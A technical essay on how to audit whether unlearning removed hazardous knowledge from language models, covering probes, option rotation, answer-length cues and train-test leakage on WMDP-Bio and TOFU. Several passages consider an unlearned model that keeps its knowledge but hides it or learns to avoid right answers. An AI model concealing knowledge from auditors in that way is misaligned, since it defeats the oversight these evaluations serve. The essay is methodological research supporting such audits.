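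Unlearning can also change which options a model prefers. *Leak@k* (2025) describes a test on WMDP-Bio with a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, an RMU model 62.5%, and a model unlearned with NPO (negative preference optimization) 94.2%. The RMU model spread its remaining choices almost evenly over A to D, with 23% to 27% of them going to each, so it showed no strong preference for a position. But the test scored the options' text, not their letters, so it can't rule out a preference for a letter.

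### How a lost binding can hide knowledge

Unlearning could also leave a model able to recognise the right option but unable to connect it to a letter. Suppose that a model knows the right option for a share $s$ of the questions and binds it to its letter for a share $b$ of those. If the letter is random whenever either step fails, a letter probe can reach

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + 0.75\,s\,b.$$

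With $s = 0.6$ and perfect binding, accuracy is 70%. If unlearning leaves the knowledge intact but reduces binding to $b = 0.1$, accuracy drops to 29.5%. A model with perfect binding and knowledge of 6% of the questions would score the same. At $b = 0$, accuracy is 25% for any value of $s$. The letter probe therefore measures the product of knowledge and binding, and an auditor can't tell from a low score alone which of them is missing.

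This failure is plausible for a method like RMU. The results of Wong and colleagues suggest that the choice of option has to pass through several layers to get from the end of the list to the last token, and RMU disrupts the hidden states on hazardous text along the way. Information about the right option might survive at the line breaks but never reach the bracket before the letter, or RMU might destroy it at the line breaks too.

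The evidence from unlearned models is mixed. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 40% of an RMU model's answers on WMDP-Bio were a valid letter, and about 40% of those were correct. Neither the model's letter logits nor linear probes recovered much more. The result shows that unlearning can damage a model's ability to answer in the required format, without showing that the model kept much of the knowledge.

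A direct test would use the yes-or-no probe at the end of each option. If it picks the right option well above its floor while a letter probe at the last token stays near 25%, the model has kept the knowledge but lost the binding. If both probes are at their floors, lost binding no longer explains the result well, though the knowledge may still exist in a form that neither probe can read. The auditor should also run both probes on the base model, which is known to have the knowledge, to confirm that they work. An auditor can also avoid the letters by scoring each option by the probability that the model gives its text. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) distinguishes this from scoring the letters, and the distinction also matters for knowledge that a probe at chance can miss.

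### The true answer and the model's own answer

A four-way probe can be trained to predict either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained both kinds on the same hidden states, taken at the final token of the prompt. They call the first a *knowledge probe* and the second a *prediction probe*. A letter probe as defined for the WMDP audit is a knowledge probe.

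In tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the knowledge probe did far better than the model on some benchmarks. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age.

| Benchmark | Llama: model → knowledge probe | Qwen: model → knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% → 76.3% | 58.8% → 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age | 59.9% → 89.1% | 83.2% → 92.5% |
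| MMLU, science subjects | 54.7% → 54.9% | 65.2% → 65.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0% → 85.2% | 90.9% → 90.9% |

Prediction probes were often more than 90% accurate, so the hidden states also contained the model's own answer, in a largely separate form. Park and colleagues found that the angle between the two sets of probe directions was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and close to 90 degrees in the later layers, about the angle expected between two random sets.

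An audit of unlearning needs the knowledge probe. If a developer trained a model to answer A to every biology question, a prediction probe would learn to output A and score 100%, whether the model had kept all of its biology knowledge or none. This is the most extreme case of a letter preference raising a score above 25%, and it can happen even when the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters. A knowledge probe would score no better than its floor if the biology knowledge were gone, and could score higher if the model had only learned to hide it.

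The prediction probe is still useful for checking that a classifier can work on RMU's abnormal hidden states, where it might fail for purely numerical reasons. If a prediction probe works well on these states while the knowledge probe scores 25%, the auditor can at least rule out numerical failure as the explanation. The check is worthless for a model that always gives the same letter, since a probe can then succeed by ignoring the hidden state.

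Wong and colleagues describe the label of their four-way probe sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the symbol the model outputs. The two usually agree on easy questions, so this probably matters little for their conclusions. After unlearning, the two would disagree on most WMDP questions, so auditors have to state which one they used.

In the table, the gap between the probe and the model's own answers almost vanished on the two tests of factual knowledge, which are the most similar to WMDP. For an ordinary model, then, a knowledge probe may tell an auditor little about such questions beyond what the model's answers show. An unlearned model could be different, because its developer has trained it to stop giving the right answers. The large gaps also need careful interpretation, since a probe trained on hundreds of TruthfulQA questions might learn what true answers in that dataset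 tend to look like.

Park and colleagues offer some evidence that the model can use what the probe finds. During a run, they made the smallest change to the hidden states that would match the prediction probe's four scores to the knowledge probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. The same kind of change also raised Qwen's accuracy slightly, from 41.7% to 44.2%, in a test where it wrote its answers freely and there were no option letters to shift towards.

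### Rotating the options

The usual remedy for letter and position effects is to ask each question several times with its options in different places. A *rotation* moves each option up one letter, with the option at A going to D. After four rotations, each option has appeared once at every letter. Zheng and colleagues call this cyclic permutation. It takes four runs per question, whereas testing every possible order takes 24.

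The heart question shows what rotation can and cannot correct. A hypothetical model has some knowledge, giving the heart a weight of 0.4 and each other organ 0.2, but it also has a strong letter preference, giving A a weight of 0.7 and each other letter 0.1. Following Zheng and colleagues, we assume that the probability of an answer is proportional to the option's weight times its letter's weight. In the original order, the liver at A gets $0.7\times 0.2 = 0.14$, the heart at B gets $0.1\times 0.4 = 0.04$, and the lung and the kidney get 0.02 each. Dividing by their sum, 0.22, gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09, so the model answers A.

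| Options from A to D | Right letter | Model's answer | Probability of the heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| liver, heart, lung, kidney | B | A, the liver | 0.18 |
| heart, lung, kidney, liver | A | A, the heart | 0.82 |
| lung, kidney, liver, heart | D | A, the lung | 0.18 |
| kidney, liver, heart, lung | C | A, the kidney | 0.18 |

The model answers A every time and is right exactly once, so its accuracy over the four rotations is 25%. Any model that always picks the same letter gets this score on every question, regardless of luck. The model also names a different organ in each rotation, so its choices are completely inconsistent. A model that knew the answer well enough would name the heart all four times.

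This model's answers look the same as those of a model with no knowledge of the heart, but its probabilities differ. Averaged over the rotations, it assigns 0.34 to the heart and 0.22 to each of the other organs. A model with no knowledge would assign 0.25 to each of the four.

In the test by Zheng and colleagues, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 25.0% on MMLU, which an unlearning audit would read as no knowledge. When they averaged its probabilities over four rotations, it scored 34.4%. Across all 20 models, averaging raised MMLU accuracy by 4.9 points. A steady preference affects a trained letter probe less than it affects a model's answers, because the probe can cancel the preference with its four constants $b_k$, though not if the preference changes from question to question.

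Rotation also reveals the letter preference. Each organ appears once at each letter over the four orders, so averaging each letter's log probabilities cancels out the effects of the organs. In the example, this leaves the 7-to-1 preference for A over any other letter. Zheng and colleagues found that they could estimate the preference from 5% of the questions and use it to correct the rest. This takes about 15% more computation than a single run, while rotating every question takes four times as much.

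For a probe, the auditor takes a hidden state from each of the four prompts and updates the correct label to match the option order. The 637 test questions of WMDP-Bio become 2,548 prompts, and each letter is correct in exactly 637 of them. The letters are also balanced in the training half, so there is no majority label, and a probe that learns only how often each letter is correct scores exactly 25%. The estimate is still less precise than one from 2,548 separate questions, because the prompts come from only 637 different questions.

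All four rotations of a question have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. If three versions of the heart question are in the training half and the fourth is in the test half, the probe has been trained three times with the heart as the right answer and may pick it in the fourth, which raises the score even if the model holds no knowledge of the answer. The leak can also lower the score. If the right letters in the training versions are A, C and D, a probe that has memorised the question will avoid B, the right letter in the test version.

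Several recent papers use rotation or something close to it. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, applies four rotations to each question, averages the accuracy and subtracts the measured preference for each letter. After these corrections, a method called FASD still scored close to 25% on the forget set, so letter preference did not explain its low score. The paper also records how often the model ranks the right answer last of the four. A model that lacks the knowledge should rank it last about 25% of the time. A much higher rate would mean the model can still identify the right answer and has learned to avoid it.

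A stricter rule counts a question as correct only if the model gets all of its rotations right. *WOVEN* (2026), a paper on training image-and-text models, uses this rule and calls it circular evaluation. If a model picks letters at random with probabilities $q_A$ to $q_D$, it gets all four rotations right with probability $q_A q_B q_C q_D$. This probability is highest when the model picks each letter equally often, at $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%, and it is zero for a model that always picks A. The base model in *WOVEN* scored 0.4% on the SPAR-Bench test, as expected of a model that doesn't use the content of the options.

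That tiny floor holds only for guesses that ignore the options. A model that always picks the longest option would pick the same one in every rotation, and would be right in all four whenever that option was the answer. Even if length were unrelated to correctness, this would happen on about 25% of questions.

The pattern of right answers within each question can be more informative than the total. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a test of ten questions, each asked with its answer options in all 24 orders. A model that always chose the same letter would get 60 of the 240 versions right. The model got 227 right before unlearning, which rules out a fixed preference, and 114 afterwards. It could have reached 114 by getting about half of the questions right in nearly every order, which would suggest that it forgot some facts and kept others. It could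 also have got every question right in about half of the orders, which would suggest that it still has the knowledge but can no longer use it reliably. With only ten questions, the total is a rough estimate in either case.

Rotation changes the letter assigned to each option but not the option's text. If the right answer is longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones, it stays so at all four letters, and a probe that relies on these cues will be as consistent across rotations as one that detects knowledge.

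## Answer length and wording as cues

Exam writers often put more detail into the right answer than the wrong ones, because a true statement tends to need qualifying. Students know this and pick the longest option when they are stuck.

Choosing the longest option works well on WMDP-Bio. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* that the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported 46% in *Deep Ignorance*. The figures may differ because the two teams measured length or handled ties differently.

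Either number is a problem for an audit that treats 25% as the floor. Picking the longest option requires no knowledge of biology, yet it would score higher than all three RMU models in the WMDP paper. It would also score about the same as gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model that scored 44.0% before any unlearning.

### Cues in the WMDP questions

Wording can be a cue as well as length. Farrell and colleagues report that options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are correct most of the time in WMDP-Bio. The model gemma-2b-it tends to choose these options regardless of the others. It even chose "All of the above" when the researchers moved it to the top of the list, with no options above it.

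There is less evidence on cybersecurity. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) suspected that some WMDP-Cyber questions were easy to guess. They compared 21 questions on which an unlearned model's accuracy rose under attack with 7 on which it didn't. The right option was the longest in 52% of the first group and 14% of the second.

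The counts are 11 of 21 against 1 of 7. If length made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.18 (Fisher's exact test), so the pattern is only suggestive. Even 0.18 is probably too low, because Sondej and Yang checked length on the same questions in which a language model, asked to look for text patterns, had already reported that the right options were often the most detailed. On the other hand, they had first dropped every question whose answer ran to 60 characters or more, or was "all of the above" or "none of the above", which removed the most obvious cues.

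One of their examples can be guessed from its wording rather than from answer length. It is a question about what the "max_len" flag does in LibFuzzer, a software testing tool. The right answer, that it sets the maximum length of a test input, is the shortest of the four. Someone who has never heard of LibFuzzer can still get it, because "len" looks like "length" and the wrong options are about jobs, mutations and time.

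A broader measure is *choices-only accuracy*, a model's accuracy when it sees the options without the question. O'Brien and colleagues measured it on WMDP-Bio and found that Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Memorisation probably does not explain the Llama 3.3 score, since that model's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. All three models got the same 405 questions right, or 32% of the benchmark. If each had guessed blindly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions, or one in 64.

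### Selecting the questions that a model gets right

Auditors have good reason to test unlearning only on questions the base model can answer, since unlearning can't remove knowledge the model never had. To be as sure as possible that the model knew the answers, Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions that gemma-2b-it got right in all 24 orders of the options, which left 172 of the 1,273.

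The rule screens out letter preferences and almost all luck, but like rotation, it doesn't screen out a habit of picking the longest option. Farrell and colleagues had picked the 172 questions as the safest evidence of knowledge. When they removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer options, the model still got 39 of the 172 (23%) right in all 24 orders, and 72 (42%) right in at least 20 of them.

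This raises the floor for the selected set. Suppose unlearning removed all the biology knowledge but left the guessing habits intact, and the 39 questions depend only on those habits. The model would still answer those 39 correctly and guess about a quarter of the other 133, for a score of about 42%. An auditor who expected 25% would think a lot of knowledge had survived.

Farrell and colleagues don't say how many of the rejected questions are guessable in the same way, so we can't tell from their counts whether selection made the problem worse. Results from O'Brien and colleagues show that selection can make it worse. They trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on an ordinary corpus, and it correctly answered 73.3% of the 405 guessable questions (about 297) and 43.2% of the other 868 (about 375). If an auditor kept only the questions this model got right, guessable questions would make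 up 44% of the test set, up from 32% in the full benchmark.

Sondej and Yang used a less strict filter, dropping questions on which Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random guessing, but this still biases the set in the same direction. A probe trained on such a set also has more cues to learn from.

### Whether probes read the cues

WMDP contains these cues, and language models can do well on it without seeing the questions. A given letter probe may also pick up the cues, but this is an inference, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on an unlearned model.

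A linear probe could easily learn to choose the longest option. The hidden state at the last token could carry the lengths of all four options. If a weighted sum can recover each length, the probe only has to make each option's score grow with its length, so that the longest option gets the highest score. The probe could also use the model's own answer biases. If a model tends to choose "All of the above", its hidden state probably reflects that tendency, and a probe can learn to follow it without any information about length.

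The closest direct test comes from a different task. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B some premises and a proposed conclusion, and trained a linear probe on its hidden states to judge whether the conclusion followed. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.962. It still reached 0.817 when they removed the premises from the prompt and 0.828 when they substituted another problem's premises, so much of the signal was in the conclusion itself.

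How well the probe did without premises depended on the kind of false conclusion. When the false conclusion was a true sentence with "not" added, which often sounds odd, the probe scored 0.933 without any premises. When it used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe scored only 0.592 without premises, against 0.915 with them. The probe used both the logic and the wording, and only the role-swap test separated the two.

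Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which the wording of an answer doesn't indicate whether it is true. The model reads a list of moves on a grid and judges a proposed end point. Every false end point is the true end point of some other walk, so false answers look like true ones. The probe scored 0.500 without the moves, the expected chance level, and 0.704 with them on walks of two or three steps.

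The cues were even more predictive when models wrote their own conclusions. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The wrong conclusions were often fragments, which can be spotted without access to the model's internals.

These results come from correctness judgments by ordinary models, so the numbers don't transfer to a letter probe on WMDP. But they give reason to doubt that a probe ignores length and wording when those features predict the label.

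### Controls for length and wording

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a hidden-state probe as evidence of something inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier that uses only prompt features, such as length, topic and keywords. Otherwise the probe may succeed because "the hidden state encodes the prompt, which encodes the answer". According to the paper, studies that use probes omit this control more often than any other.

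For length alone, the control doesn't need a language model. The auditor records the lengths of the four options, $\ell_A$ to $\ell_D$, and fits

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\ell_k)}{\sum_{j\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\exp(\beta\,\ell_j)}$$

on the probe's training half. There is only one number to learn, $\beta$. If it comes out positive, the classifier always picks the longest option, and on WMDP-Bio it should score somewhere around 42% to 46%.

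Floors of 42% and 46% are much higher than the 25% expected from random guessing. Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. That score comes from the model's own answers, but the calculation is the same for a probe. With a floor of 25%, the score is 52% of the way from the floor to a perfect result. With a floor of 42% it is 37% of the way, and with 46% it is 33%. The higher floors may understate the model's knowledge, because it could answer many questions where the longest option is right from knowledge alone, without using length.

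The length control, which always picks the longest option, would get about 268 of the 637 test questions right, about 90 more than a letter probe with 28% accuracy on an unlearned model. Such a probe therefore fails to use a length cue in the prompt. Unlearning may have removed the length information from the hidden states, or the states may never have held it in a form that a linear probe could use. The 636 training questions may also have been too few for a probe with 16,388 parameters to learn the pattern.

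An auditor can narrow down why a letter probe scores at chance by training a second probe, on both the base model and the unlearned one, to predict the letter of the *longest* option. If this length probe works on the base model but fails on the unlearned one, unlearning has damaged information that has nothing to do with biology, so a low letter-probe score is weak evidence about knowledge in particular. If the length probe works on the unlearned model while the letter probe stays at 25%, the letter probe is missing a usable signal and could be missing knowledge too.

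A word-count classifier can detect wording cues as well as length. It learns which words go with which label from how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. On WMDP-Bio it would probably learn to favour "above" and "both". *Structured but Silent* (2026) used this control for probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right on 94.0% of ordinary requests and the word-count classifier on 83.3%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5% and the classifier's to 38.6%. The probe's lead doubled from 11 points to 22, so test items with misleading cues are worth writing.

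In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) computed six features of each answer in the two-option version of TruthfulQA, including its length, number of negations and rate of hedging words. Using only these features, without the question, a linear classifier identified right and wrong answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Leaving out the negation count lowered this to 62.5%. Many TruthfulQA questions are about popular myths, so the true answer is often a denial. A cue like this might explain part of the gap that Park and colleagues found on TruthfulQA, though the two versions of the test aren't directly comparable. In HaluEval, a set of real and invented answers, the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, and the same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973.

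Unlike the controls above, the *question-removed control* doesn't depend on someone thinking of the right features. The auditor deletes the question from every prompt, collects new hidden states and trains a new probe on them. A new probe is needed because the old one might fail only because the prompts differ from those it was trained on. If the new probe does about as well as the original, the original score is no evidence that the model connected the question with its answer. The control can't detect cues that work only when the question is present, like the one in the LibFuzzer question. A high score without the question can also reflect knowledge rather than a cue, because a model with some knowledge of biology may distinguish true statements from false ones without the question.

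Question difficulty is another cue for a correctness probe. If easy questions come with mostly right answers and hard ones with mostly wrong answers, the probe can succeed by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. When the test pooled all questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. This comparison is fair only if both answers are written in the same style.

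### Matched and filtered question sets

Another approach is to remove some of the questions whose longest option is correct, so that always picking the longest option scores 25%. Going by the 42% figure, the longest option is right in about 535 WMDP-Bio questions and wrong in about 738. An auditor would drop 289 of the 535, leaving 246 of them and 984 questions in total. Going by the 46% figure, 916 questions would remain.

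An audit can check for a length cue without discarding questions by reporting the probe's accuracy separately for questions where the longest option is correct and questions where it isn't. A probe that relied entirely on length would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. A probe that reads only knowledge should score about the same on both, unless the questions in one group are harder.

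Namjoo and colleagues automated the matching for all six of their features, but their procedure, Audit-Prune, doesn't protect against cues outside those six. It scores each pair of answers by how strongly the pair reinforces the dataset's overall pattern. It then removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC falls to a chosen limit. Finally, it restores any pair that doesn't push the AUROC back over the limit. On TruthfulQA, this cut the dataset from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528.

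O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 WMDP-Bio questions that all three models had guessed from the options, and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. They needed the subset because they had trained models from scratch on a corpus without most documents that mention biological threats. Their weaker filter let some of these documents back into the last stage of training if a classifier judged them harmless. The models trained on filtered data are close to a retrained reference for the model trained on the full corpus.

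| Training corpus | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable | 868 robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

(The last row doesn't quite add up. Its two subsets imply 39.3% overall.)

Models that had read little or nothing on the subject still scored about 40% on the full benchmark. This is direct evidence that 25% is too low a floor for WMDP-Bio, at least when models of this kind answer in their own words rather than through a probe.

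Even on the robust questions, the filtered models scored about 9 or 10 points above 25%. Some of this margin may come from general biology that the filter was right to leave in, or from hazardous text that it missed. Some probably comes from cues, because a question stayed in the robust set if even one of the three models failed to guess it from the choices alone. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly from each model's total leaves choices-only accuracies on the robust questions of 33.5% for Llama 3.3, 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2.

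O'Brien and colleagues also made a *cloze* version, in which the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator computes the log-probability of each option's text separately, divides it by the option's length so that short answers have no built-in advantage, and picks the highest. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "All of the above", which left 1,076. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, so their remaining success on the robust questions seems to have depended on comparing the options. However, the cloze format is also harder for a model that knows the subject, so it may hide some weak knowledge. A letter probe can't use cloze prompts, because they have no letters, but a correctness probe could score each answer separately.

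*Deep Ignorance* reports two further results that help to separate knowledge from test-taking skill. To check whether the low scores came from a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 of them from other subjects. Both models gained only about 2 points on the robust set. The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false texts about biological threats, and this often raised the scores. False texts shouldn't teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting the cues.

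### Working out the question from its options

Choices-only accuracy can also overstate the problem. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchMarker* that a model may succeed without the question by inferring what the question was. In one of their examples, the choices are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it might use real knowledge to notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling and pick the can for the right reason.

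To distinguish shortcuts from inferring the missing question, one study had language models answer from the options alone, reasoning step by step, and then guess the question. Another model judged whether the guess meant the same as the original. The study counted a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, this gave a shortcut rate of 6%, compared with 83% when measured by choices-only accuracy.

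The 6% is probably too low. A model that can reconstruct a question may not have used it to pick the answer, and Namjoo and colleagues reach 68.9% on the two-option version with six features and no reconstruction. A model could also pass the test without reasoning by remembering the question from its options, since Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online.

WMDP wasn't among the 12 benchmarks in their study, but the filtered models' scores give some idea of the answer. Filtering removed between a third and a half of the score above 25% on the 405 guessable questions, and about half on the robust ones. If the guessable questions tested only exam technique, taking biology out of the training corpus should barely have affected scores on them. For example, one of the 405 asks what a certain influenza enzyme does. The correct option, that it copies the virus's segmented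 RNA genome, is the longest, so a model could pick it for its length. A model that knows how influenza viruses are built could also recognise it as the only true statement on the list, and unlearning is supposed to remove some of that knowledge. Dropping all 405 questions would lose this evidence along with the cues, so it is better to report a probe's accuracy on the guessable and robust questions separately.

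## What the probe learns from its own training data

The length and wording of the options can give away an answer to anyone who reads them. A trained probe can also learn from its training data, which is half of the forget set with the right answers attached. If the two halves are similar, the probe may apply what it learned from the first half to the second and score above 25%, even if the model has kept none of the knowledge.

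If ten questions about one invented novelist are split between training and test halves, a classifier can learn things from the first half that help it on the second, whether or not the model ever knew anything about her. Suppose a training question asks what genre she writes in, and the right answer is crime fiction. A test question asks which prize she won, and only one of the four options is a prize for crime writing. A classifier that has linked the novelist with crime would lean towards the right prize. The halves may also share a question template, a topic or a style of writing right answers.

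### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a measure of how much a probe can learn by itself. Its probes used the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as "singular noun". A high score might mean that the hidden states encoded grammar, or that the probe had memorised which words are usually nouns.

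To measure memorisation, they built a *control task*. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a part of speech at random and gave that label to every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might be a verb in every sentence. ELMo couldn't have learned labels that the researchers made up afterwards. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

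$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 points |

The probe with a hidden layer was no better at grammar than the linear probe, but it was much better at memorising. Restricting the linear probe to ten weighted sums (rank 10) reduced memorisation and barely lowered its grammar accuracy. These results support using linear probes in unlearning audits, though even a linear probe can memorise a lot. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a letter probe can fit almost any labelling of 636 training questions perfectly, so its accuracy on the training half is uninformative.

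Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily identify the word being processed from the first layer. An audit that plots accuracy by layer could likewise favor a less selective layer.

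For an unlearning audit, the equivalent of a word is an *entity*, such as an author, a virus or a piece of software. The auditor assigns each entity a random letter, labels every question about that entity with it, and trains a letter probe on these labels. If 40% of the test questions concern entities from the training half, a probe that identifies all of these entities would score $0.40 + 0.60\times 0.25 = 55\%$ on the control task, and a probe that identifies none would score 25%.

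A high control score only warns that a probe may be relying on recognising the entity. In the real answer key, the right letter varies between questions about the same entity, so recognising the entity gives a letter probe little help unless the same option text keeps being right. It can help a correctness probe more, because that probe judges the text of one answer at a time. It could learn, for example, that answers mentioning crime fiction tend to be right for our novelist.

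*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will rescue an answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper tests for this with two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An auditor could likewise shuffle right and wrong labels among the answers about each author. If the real probe did no better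 than the shuffled one, it would have learned only which authors tend to have right answers.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best solution is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for any new word. Memorisation isn't enough for real grammar, since "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels must be absent from the hidden states. If a hidden state identifies the word, it contains everything a classifier needs to look up the label.

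Selectivity also shows less than readers sometimes assume. It helps to rule out memorisation by the probe, but a cue in the questions can raise it as easily as knowledge can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that the hidden states encode the property. On WMDP-Bio, however, a probe that always picked the longest option would score 42% to 46% on the real labels and about 25% on random ones, giving it a selectivity of 17 to 21 points without using any knowledge of biology.

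The review also describes control tasks as random labels, without saying whether related questions share a label. The control detects memorisation only if they do. If every question gets its own random label, nothing in the training half helps predict labels in the test half, so even a high-capacity probe scores at chance.

### When held-out questions share an author

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* tested whether training on some TOFU questions helps a model answer others. The researchers generated TOFU-MCQ, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it had no prior knowledge of these authors. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it did significantly better on questions it had not been trained on. The researchers attribute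 this to spurious correlations in TOFU, since facts about one invented person shouldn't reveal facts about another.

That explanation assumes that the held-out questions concern other people. With ten questions per author, this is true only if the researchers kept each author's questions together. If they had split the questions at random, many held-out questions would have had a companion about the same author in the training set:

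| Training questions | Held-out questions with a companion in training |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 61% |
| 500 | 93% |

These percentages come from the chance that at least one of an author's other nine questions is in the training set. With a random split, part of the gain could therefore be ordinary learning about the authors. With a split by author, the gain would have to come from regularities that the authors share or from practice with the format. The authors probably share many regularities, since Gemma 2 9B answered more than 63% of another set of TOFU questions correctly without any training on them.

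The size of the gain doesn't carry over to probes, because fine-tuning can change how the model processes a question, whereas a linear probe can only reweight what the hidden states already contain. But the experiment shows that the training questions contain information that helps with the others, and a probe could use it if the hidden states made it easy to read. Training a letter probe on Phi-1.5's hidden states before any fine-tuning would test this directly. Its score on held-out questions would be a floor for TOFU-MCQ, because the model has nothing to forget at that stage.

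*Splitting by entity* removes one source of leakage between training and test questions. The auditor puts all ten questions about an author on the same side of the split, just as all four rotations of a question have to stay together. For TOFU-MCQ, that could mean 100 authors for training and 100 for testing. WMDP has no ready-made groups, so the auditor would have to sort the questions by organism, software tool or source document. Comparing the probe's accuracy on a random split and a grouped split also gives an estimate of the leak. If accuracy fell from 35% to 28% when the auditor kept entities together, repeated entities would probably explain most of the apparent knowledge.

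A grouped split does not control for patterns shared across the whole benchmark. If the question writer made right answers more detailed for every author, a probe could learn this pattern from 100 authors and apply it to the other 100.

### Labels that differ in more than knowledge

A probe's training labels may also reflect something other than knowledge. *LUMOS* trains its correctness probe on right answers from the answer key and wrong answers taken, where possible, from the model's own responses, with randomly chosen wrong options used otherwise. If the model's responses differ from the key in length, phrasing or format, the probe could learn to distinguish the two sources rather than true answers from false ones. This is an inference from the design, not a finding of the paper. The risk is smaller for the factual questions in *LUMOS* because the prompt asks for a single letter, which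 leaves little room for differences in style.

Even without a difference in style, a wrong answer taken from the model's responses is one the model found plausible, whereas a random wrong option may not be. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by giving lower scores to answers the model prefers. This is also an inference, but some of the paper's results suggest that its probe picks up more than knowledge. *LUMOS* includes questions about events after the release cutoff of its OLMo 2 models, and it drops any question that one of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly in free text. An uninformative probe would be expected to give the right answers an average probability of 0.5. On the two sets of such questions, the averages were 0.61 and 0.64 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.51 on both for the 32-billion-parameter model. When the prompt included five worked examples, the larger model's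 average rose to 0.70 on one set. Knowledge of the events is unlikely to explain these results, but style, guessable wording or a general tendency to call answers right could each do so.

The problem is clearer when a probe is trained to predict a question's subject. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell WMDP questions from MMLU questions, for use as a filter that detects hazardous questions and blocks correct answers. They froze the weights of LLaMA-2-7b, which had not been through unlearning, and trained a linear output layer on half of the questions. The filter lowered accuracy on the other half of WMDP-Bio from 63.7% to 31.7% and hardly changed accuracy on MMLU's college biology questions.

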